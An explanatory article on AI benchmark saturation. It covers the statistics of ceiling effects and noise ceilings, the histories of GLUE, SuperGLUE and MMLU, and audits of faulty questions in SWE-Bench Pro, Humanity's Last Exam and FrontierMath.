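# Benchmark saturation and the scientific case for building harder AI tests

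## What does it mean for an AI benchmark to be saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are mostly exam-style questions with a known answer or programming jobs that a computer can check. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Developers publish these scores with each new model and use them to judge which models need stronger safeguards.

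Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people got on the same tasks. This baseline can be well below 100%. Human experts, for example, score 74.4% on Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, plots the best model's score on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the people did. A model can pass the human baseline without reaching the maximum score, so a benchmark can still distinguish between models after the best of them have passed the baseline.

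A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the highest level it allows and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Researchers who then build a harder test regard doing so as ordinary measurement practice, because a test on which all the leading models score the same cannot be used to compare them. Critics call it moving the goalposts, because the standard changes once a model has met it.

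### Why scores stop separating models near the top

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, gives a simple account of the problem. Suppose that each model has a single number for its ability and each question a single number for its difficulty. In the version that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

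When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises steeply as ability exceeds difficulty, then levels off towards 100%. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies the same equation to AI systems instead of examinees. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that treating a system's total score as a complete summary of its ability implies this equation, provided that its answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed.

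The table shows calculated results for two models 0.5 units of ability apart on three 500-question tests: an easy one, one whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, and a very hard one. Within each test, all questions are equally difficult. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the gap between the two models' scores. By convention, a gap has to exceed about two standard errors to be taken seriously.

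| Difficulty of the test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units below the weaker model | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Equal to the weaker model | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 units above the weaker model | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but only the matched test shows it clearly, because matching increases the gap in scores more than it increases the noise. When a model gets a question right with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1−p), which is about 0.05 at 95.3% and 0.25 at 50%. Each question on the matched test is therefore noisier, and the standard error of the gap is 2.6 times as large, but the gap itself is almost seven times as large. The slope of the Rasch curve also equals p(1−p), so the gap between two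 similar models grows in proportion to p(1−p), while the standard error grows only with the square root of p(1−p).

A researcher could get the same resolution by lengthening the easy test, but it would need about 3,500 questions, compared with 500 for the matched test. The bottom row shows that a replacement test far too hard for every current model also separates them poorly, because all the scores bunch near zero.

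Real benchmarks are messier than this because questions vary in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and some favour particular models for reasons unrelated to overall ability. The approach is still useful. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) applied it to 29 language test sets and 18 models. They found that some sets, such as the commonsense reasoning test HellaSwag, still separated strong models, while others, such as the sentence-comparison sets SNLI and MNLI, looked saturated.

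Psychologists call the bunching of scores at the top of a scale a ceiling effect. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) includes a simulation in which the questions stay fixed while the examinees improve, until about a quarter of them answer everything correctly. Among the top fifth of examinees, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from about 0.55 to 0.28, and the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to about 43. Rescaling the scores cannot restore the lost information, because two examinees with identical answers get identical estimates under any formula.

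That simulation used only right-or-wrong marks, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an attempt to use transcripts, the full records of how models worked through each task. The researchers took only questions that the best older models all got right, kept only correct solutions, and had an AI judge compare them in pairs. They used these comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat, but perfect scores alone cannot support a better one. The method was also inconsistent. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year periods. Judges from late 2024 also underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem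 at length before answering, and reliable estimates are most needed when a new type of model appears.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that old tests can remain useful. It studies CORE-Bench, on which AI agents (models that can run programs and take many steps) must reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' code. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the runners-up tied at 97.4%, a difference of one task. Accuracy could no longer rank the leaders, but the benchmark still revealed large differences between scaffolds, the software through which a model acts. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Nadgir and colleagues therefore prefer the term "accuracy saturation" and would keep using the benchmark for other purposes.

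### The noise ceiling

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 95%. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and models that cluster just below it can look as if they still have room to improve.

A few bad questions can matter a great deal. Roughly 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are invalid, Truong and colleagues report, and revising the test moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. (The far higher error rate that Stanford HAI gives for GSM8K comes from the 50 questions that Truong and colleagues' statistical screen ranked as most suspect, so it does not describe the whole test.)

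Programming benchmarks have had worse problems. In Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives a description of a change to a real piece of software and must write code that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as the replacement for an older test that had leaked into training data. By the time OpenAI published an audit, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks was 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026).

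OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks in the audit. AI agents examined these in depth, with a researcher making the final call, and found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a faulty task. The task description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

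Models had already scored above 80%, so the noise ceiling cannot simply be the 70% left after subtracting the 30% of tasks with faults. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions make correct code fail, but weak tests, which check too little, let incomplete code pass. The engineers picked weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Leaving those out, about 23 to 25% of the tasks could fail correct code, which would put the ceiling at 75 to 77%. This estimate is rough because a model may guess an unstated requirement or remember the original fix from its training data, and the audit may have missed weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent check of 100 random tasks, found many whose tests barely checked the requested feature. Still, it seems safe to conclude that gains beyond the 70s on this benchmark may owe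 as much to its faults as to better programming.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, drawn from 61 reports by major developers and from other widely cited tests. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and their scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are alike but still score well below the ceiling, the researchers call it stagnation. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as an example in slides on the study.

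To grade each benchmark they computed an index:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference.

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If their scores are several standard errors apart, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, and 14 of those had very high saturation.

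They then looked for properties associated with saturation. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, with 54.5% of those over five years old saturated compared with 42.9% of those under two. Larger tests had lower index values. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping a benchmark secret, using open-ended answers and covering several languages made no reliable difference. Age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that combined all these properties.

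Some of these findings are firmer than others. The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as only suggestive. More than two in five of the youngest benchmarks were already saturated, so being new offers little protection. The result on secrecy rests on four private benchmarks out of 60, which is too few to show that private tests do not help. The effect of expert curation is hard to separate from that of age, because the crowdsourced tests in the sample are older. Part of the link between large tests and low index values is arithmetic, because the number of questions enters the formula through the standard error.

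A deeper problem is that the index measures only the spread of the top scores, not how close they are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the top. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, gets an index of 0.99 with scores of about 79%, which they describe as a case of stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are therefore ones whose leading models have similar scores, and an unknown number of them are not saturated under the definition.

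Akhtar and colleagues also calculate the standard error in an unusual way, treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would almost never count as saturated. The labels depend heavily on this choice. When they used the full n instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) kept the same label.

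MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU, has about 12,000 questions. In the scores Stanford HAI lists for early 2026, the top model has 91.16% and the fifth has 88.60%. The table shows the formula's results for these figures and for two of the study's own cases, with and without the discount.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best score | Gap from first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with full n |
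|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | about 79% | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 91.2% | 2.6 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

MMLU-Pro falls just short of high saturation when the discount treats its 12,000 questions as 110. Without the discount, the first and fifth models are 6.6 standard errors apart, and the test appears far from saturated. The truth is probably in between. The discount ignores most of the evidence, but the ordinary standard error accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. It leaves out the effect of prompt wording, which changes MMLU-Pro scores by an estimated 2%, nearly the whole gap between the first and fifth models.

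The labels also don't match the definition. By the study's criterion, two models are statistically alike when R is below 1.96, which corresponds to an index above about 0.02. MATH-500, where five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, therefore counts as saturated under either calculation, even though an index of 0.14 would give it the label "low". The study's ranking of benchmarks is more dependable than its headline figure of nearly half, which is better taken as a sign that crowding at the top is common than as a measured rate.

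Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as a failure. If a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is said to measure, then scores that converge near the ceiling may show that models have mastered the task. But scores alone cannot distinguish mastery from a test that is too coarse or too easy to game, so someone has to examine the test itself. Nadgir and colleagues examined CORE-Bench and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. After they repaired or removed these tasks, the best agents still scored close to 100%. They then tried 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original had not covered, and two of the twelve agents solved them all. This is decent evidence of mastery, although a perfect score on only 19 tasks is still compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

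## How quickly were GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU outgrown?

Researchers used GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU in turn as standard tests of how well AI models handle language. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE and SuperGLUE in under two years each, and on MMLU in a little over three.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English sentence tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another, and averages the results into one score. A typical pair from an extra diagnostic set, which does not count towards the score, is "I have never seen a hummingbird" and "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The second follows from the first, but not the other way round. The best model at launch scored 70.0, and Wang and colleagues judged that solving GLUE was beyond the methods of the time.

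GLUE had no overall human baseline until *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) provided one in May 2019. Crowdworkers received brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers answered each of up to 500 test questions per task, and their majority answers scored 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model on May 24. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model had reached 88.4 by early July.

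SuperGLUE came out the same May. Its designers kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose six more from about 30 proposals, rejecting those on which BERT, then a leading Google model, already did too well. In one question, the model must decide whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" happened because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. The best score at launch was 71.5, and the human baseline was 89.8. That baseline averaged eight human scores, four from earlier papers and four from crowdworkers. Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed it on December 29, 2020, with 89.9, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). A combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 on January 6, 2021.

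MMLU tests knowledge as well as language. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps (the answer is 40). Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, but UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering sets, had the best initial score, 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, coincidentally the same as the SuperGLUE baseline, and hoped that the test would be an "enduring and informative goalpost". *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first to pass the expert estimate, with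 90.04%, according to *Gemini* (2023).

| Benchmark | Released | First best score | Human baseline | Passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 (crowdworkers) | By early July 2019 | About 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 (mostly crowdworkers) | December 2020 | About 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 | About 39 months |

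### Are benchmark lifetimes getting shorter?

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted how long models took to reach human level on popular tests, including MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (photographs) and GLUE. They set each test's first score at −1 and human performance at 0. On that scale, GLUE's best score of 83.9 in May 2019 would be about −0.19, because models had closed 81% of the gap between the first score of 70.0 and the human score of 87.1. Kiela and colleagues observed that models once needed decades to match people on a benchmark but needed only a few years on newer ones.

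That trend did not continue after GLUE, since SuperGLUE outlasted GLUE and MMLU outlasted both. MMLU lasted longest partly because the best model started 41 points below the human baseline, compared with 18 on SuperGLUE and 17 on GLUE. Models closed each gap at roughly one point a month. Points on different tests are not equivalent, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, but they suggest that a benchmark's lifetime depends heavily on how far below human level the best model scores at release.

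A benchmark's lifetime also depends on which humans set the baseline. Crowdworkers scored only 34.5% on MMLU, so if Hendrycks and colleagues had used them as the baseline, as GLUE did, models would have passed it on the day of release. The exact date when models passed the human baseline can mislead too. Slides on *DeBERTa* show that Google's T5 had already reached 89.3 on SuperGLUE before DeBERTa's entry, and Hendrycks and colleagues were calling SuperGLUE performance "essentially human-level" in September 2020.

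Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gives two different estimates of how long benchmarks stay useful. The chapter highlights say that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate within months, citing Humanity's Last Exam, but the chapter itself says harder tests stay useful for "only a few years". The longer estimate fits GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU better. In *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the editors already expected that SuperGLUE might need a harder replacement, and the 2026 edition lists saturation among the problems that earlier editions had raised.

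### What did passing the human baseline show?

On GLUE, models could train on as many as 393,000 examples of a task and then beat crowdworkers who had seen 20. This imbalance mattered most on a task that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 72.1 on F1, which penalises both missed and false matches, and the crowdworkers scored 59.5. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write instructions that matched the official labels, so the workers were partly guessing at a convention that BERT could learn from 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its score fell to 55.8.

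GLUE's human baseline of 87.1 was described as conservative, with good reason. On a grammar task, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3, compared with the crowdworkers' 66.4. Models also did badly on GLUE's diagnostic set, which tests points of logic such as double negation. They scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while language-technology researchers averaged 0.80. A GLUE score above 87.1 was therefore good evidence that a model had learned the nine tasks, but weak evidence that it understood English as well as people do.

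The DeBERTa combination that beat the overall human score on SuperGLUE did better than people on only three of the eight tasks. Its overall lead of 0.5 points came from one of those three, MultiRC, a reading test in which several answers can be correct. Without MultiRC, people would have led by 0.7 points. People also did worst on this task, finding the full set of correct answers for only 51.9% of questions.

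Some of the human scores were also rough. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes estimates based on 100 questions per task, with a majority vote among five workers, and treats such baselines as unreliable. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points. Averaged over eight such tasks, the error would be about 1 point, which is more than either of DeBERTa's leads.

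*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) ranks people above DeBERTa again, by 88.7 to 87.6, using a geometric mean instead of the plain average. The order reverses because the calculation also includes two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out, not because of the choice of mean. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa still leads on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

MMLU's expert baseline of 89.8%, by contrast, is an estimate rather than a score measured on a group of people. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test takers at the 95th percentile of the original exams where they could find it (about 87% for US medical licensing) and made "an educated guess" elsewhere. No single person could reach that level in all 57 subjects, so Gemini Ultra's score shows a breadth of exam knowledge that no individual has. But its lead of 0.2 points over a partly guessed figure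 cannot establish that it had overtaken experts in their own fields. The model also reached that score only with a special prompting method, in which it reasoned step by step and took account of its own uncertainty.

Stanford HAI's chart shows scores as percentages of the human baseline, so weak baselines inflate them. On that scale, random guessing on MMLU gets 28% and a perfect score is 111%. The scale is also easy to misread. The technical chapter says performance on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year, although it lists a raw score of about 76% for GPT-5.1, a leading model of late 2025. The summary in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) makes clear that the near-100% figure is relative to the human baseline.

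### Faulty questions in MMLU and GSM8K

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. More than 9% of these were faulty, or an estimated 6.49% of the whole test after weighting subjects by size. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and the answer key for a logic question marks one formula correct and an equivalent one wrong.

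Because 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, a model that answered all the sound ones correctly would score at least about 93.5%. Most leading models of early to mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%, so errors can account for at most about half of the points they were missing. Gemini Ultra had already scored 90%, so the plateau looks closer to stagnation than to saturation. Wang and colleagues, who designed MMLU-Pro, suggested that models had hit a ceiling created by bad questions, but that seems too strong.

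Errors can still change the order of models. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among ten models to a four-way tie for first, based on only about 43 questions. The larger jump, from 16th place to first, overstates the effect because the 16th place comes from a longer list of models.

They also found that in law and formal logic, models matched the official answer about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. This may mean the models had memorised the answers. In law, memorisation may not be the cause, because some questions don't state that US law applies, and a model that answers under US law anyway will pick the official answer.

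The 42% error rate that Stanford HAI's chart gives for GSM8K is a count misprinted as a percentage. Truong and colleagues had experts check only the 50 most suspect questions, and the experts judged 42 of them, or 84%, invalid.

The share of faulty questions in the whole test depends on what counts as a fault. An earlier review that Truong and colleagues used had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and their own expert found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%. A separate check found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, but about 28 of those were grading problems. For example, the automatic grader could reject $7.00 when the official answer was $7. A better grader would fix these problems without changing the questions.

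### What did MMLU-Pro recover?

MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, is a harder version of MMLU. Its designers ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. They added science and mathematics problems from other sources, raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the result.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 1 point apart on MMLU, where changes in prompt wording alone could move a score by 4 to 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 72.6% and 63.7%, a gap of about 9 points, while prompt wording moved scores by only about 2 points.

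Moving away from the ceiling can explain only part of the wider gap between the two models. Under the Rasch equation, scores of 87.4% and 86.4% imply a difference in ability of about 0.09 units, which should produce a gap of about 2 points on a test where both models score around 68%. The results by subject suggest where the rest of the gap came from.

| Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Gap (points) |
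|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 55.0% | 35.9% | 19.1 |
| Physics | 74.7% | 61.0% | 13.7 |
| Mathematics | 76.1% | 62.8% | 13.3 |
| History | 70.1% | 67.7% | 2.4 |
| Psychology | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.9 |
| Law | 51.0% | 51.2% | −0.2 |

GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4 Turbo at subjects that require calculation and barely better at those that rely on recall. MMLU-Pro contains more calculation problems than MMLU, so it changed what the benchmark measured as well as how hard it was. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro, whereas most models did better on MMLU by answering directly. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, but any disadvantage from this should have made it fall behind in law and psychology too.

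MMLU-Pro's extra headroom did not last long. By early 2026, about 20 months after the benchmark's release, the top 15 models on it all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI.

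## How were harder tests built, and how long did they last?

After models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, benchmark designers tried other ways to keep tests difficult. Dynabench replaced the fixed set of questions with repeated rounds of new ones, which people wrote to make the latest model fail. Humanity's Last Exam collected questions from experts and kept those that models at the time got wrong, and FrontierMath commissioned unpublished problems from mathematicians. The best scores on these two tests rose from under 10% to over 70% within two years, and reviewers found many faulty questions in both.

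### Dynabench

Dynabench is a website on which people try to write questions that a live model will get wrong. In its sentence-inference task, a worker sees a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence that contradicts the passage but that the model might label differently. The model answers immediately, and if it is wrong, other people check that the worker's label is correct. The organisers can use the resulting examples for testing or add them to the training data. They then train a stronger model for workers to try to fool in the next round.

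Researchers can measure how often people manage to fool the model, which doesn't depend on a fixed test. The task built on three earlier rounds from the Adversarial NLI dataset. Kiela and colleagues report that models that scored over 90% on the older datasets SNLI and MNLI could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

Writing such questions soon became difficult. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers produced a confirmed model error in fewer than one in ten attempts. In a similar project on reading comprehension, valid questions took longer to write when the models were stronger, and people also did worse at answering them. Kiela and colleagues expected that the work would increasingly need expert linguists.

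In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt then proved that when data collection and training alternate in this way, models improve at first but can stop improving after only three rounds. One reason is that each new round makes up a smaller share of the training data. If a model trained on equal amounts of data from five rounds gets 4% of that data wrong, all the errors could come from a single round, on which the model would be wrong 20% of the time. Disagreement among labellers makes the problem worse. The proof doesn't show that progress must stall, and a more complicated design with nested rounds does better.

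Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to adversarial selection, which keeps only questions that current models get wrong. This guarantees low scores, but it also removes questions that test skills the models already have, even when the task depends on those skills. A driving test made up only of manoeuvres that last year's learners failed might include parallel parking but not stopping at a red light. Adversarial selection also favours models whose mistakes differ from those of the model used to choose the questions, even if they are no better overall.

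Kiela and colleagues had partly anticipated this. For a fourth round, they used two models with different architectures so that the questions would not target the weaknesses of a single model. They also argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical uses. That is a good reason to search for failures, but the failure rate still doesn't measure general ability.

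### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial selection to expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI invited specialists around the world to submit questions with short, checkable answers that a quick web search would not find. The submission system tested each question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. About 13,000 of roughly 70,000 attempts passed. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and other experts chose the final 2,500 questions, which covered dozens of subjects with an emphasis on mathematics. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether models had been overfitted to the public questions.

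The best score on the full set in the January 2025 paper was about 8%. That number is hard to interpret because the filter removed the questions that models had answered correctly, about four in five of those attempted. A model used in the filter should score close to zero on the remaining questions however much it knows, apart from lucky guesses and variation between runs. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that low scores were partly by design, but they also took them as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts. The gap may well have been real, but its size could not be determined from these scores because the filter had pushed them towards zero.

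The same applies to the finding on overconfidence. Models gave wrong answers with high confidence, and every model had a calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy) above 70%. But the filter had removed questions the models confidently got right and kept those they confidently got wrong. The models would probably have looked much better calibrated on the unfiltered submissions.

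Keeping only questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and that all of these got through. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%. Expert reviewers would then have to find these errors in questions chosen for being hard to answer.

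The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam missed many errors. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this synthetic element, which is probably neither a gas nor chemically inert. FutureHouse pointed out that reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions and got a lower figure of about 18%.

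*HLE-Verified* (February 2026) reviewed the whole exam. Its reviewers accepted about a quarter of the questions unchanged, repaired a little under half, and set aside the remaining 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

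In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the original exam. Some of the rise comes from a change in conditions, because that model could use tools and the January 2025 models could not. If the 18% error rate for chemistry and biology answers applied to the whole exam, the noise ceiling would be about 82%, so the score may be closer to the limit than it looks. However, that error rate may not hold for mathematics.

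The exam could still distinguish between some leading models in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores with tools of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. That gap is more than five standard errors on 2,500 questions. But three Claude models scored within 1.4 points of one another.

Phan and colleagues wrote in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

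### FrontierMath

FrontierMath uses unpublished problems and avoids multiple choice. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024 with 300 problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems fall into three tiers, from hard undergraduate problems to ones that might occupy a doctoral student early in a research project. Leading models solved under 2% at launch, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several years.

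Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, so a computer can grade it. The model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). A model can sometimes find the correct answer without proving that it is right.

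Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers had each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into one problem. The best score at launch was about 5%. 量子位 reports that models had solved only three problems across all their attempts, and that those solutions relied on correct assumptions the models had not properly justified.

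#### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and can see much of it, which raises the question of whether its models have an unfair advantage. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest. These counts exclude a few published examples.

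The held-back material allows a check. If access to solutions had helped, OpenAI's models should do worse where OpenAI lacked them.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. The results show no sign of a large advantage, but only 20 problems on Tier 4 and 53 solutions on the lower tiers were held back, so a small advantage could easily go undetected.

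OpenAI's own scores need separate caution because its early figures for the models o3 and o3-mini differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems (an early 180 instead of the later 290).

#### The 2026 audit

OpenAI also found more errors in the FrontierMath problems than it had expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for possible errors, which mathematicians then reviewed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, changed or removed even more problems than that.

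| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors in FrontierMath as "small but critical". All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. The original version had therefore been more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

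The audit casts doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could not do. In October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the likely limit for the models of the time below 70%. As a check, Epoch's researcher gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had not solved, and it solved none. Some of these failures may not reflect the model's limits, because some of the ten problems may have been impossible to get right. If most of the errors found later made the official answer wrong or the problem unanswerable, the noise ceiling would have been only about 58%. It is unclear how many of the ten were impossible, because a small error in the wording need not change the answer.

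An audit of this kind can also bias scores upwards, because it is likely to miss wrong reference answers that the models also give, while those that every model disagrees with are easy to flag. The mathematicians' review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since they too began with the problems that the models had flagged.

On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the original, so the rise reflects both better models and corrected questions. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI has not published. According to 量子位, Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had tried numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was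 close to his own.

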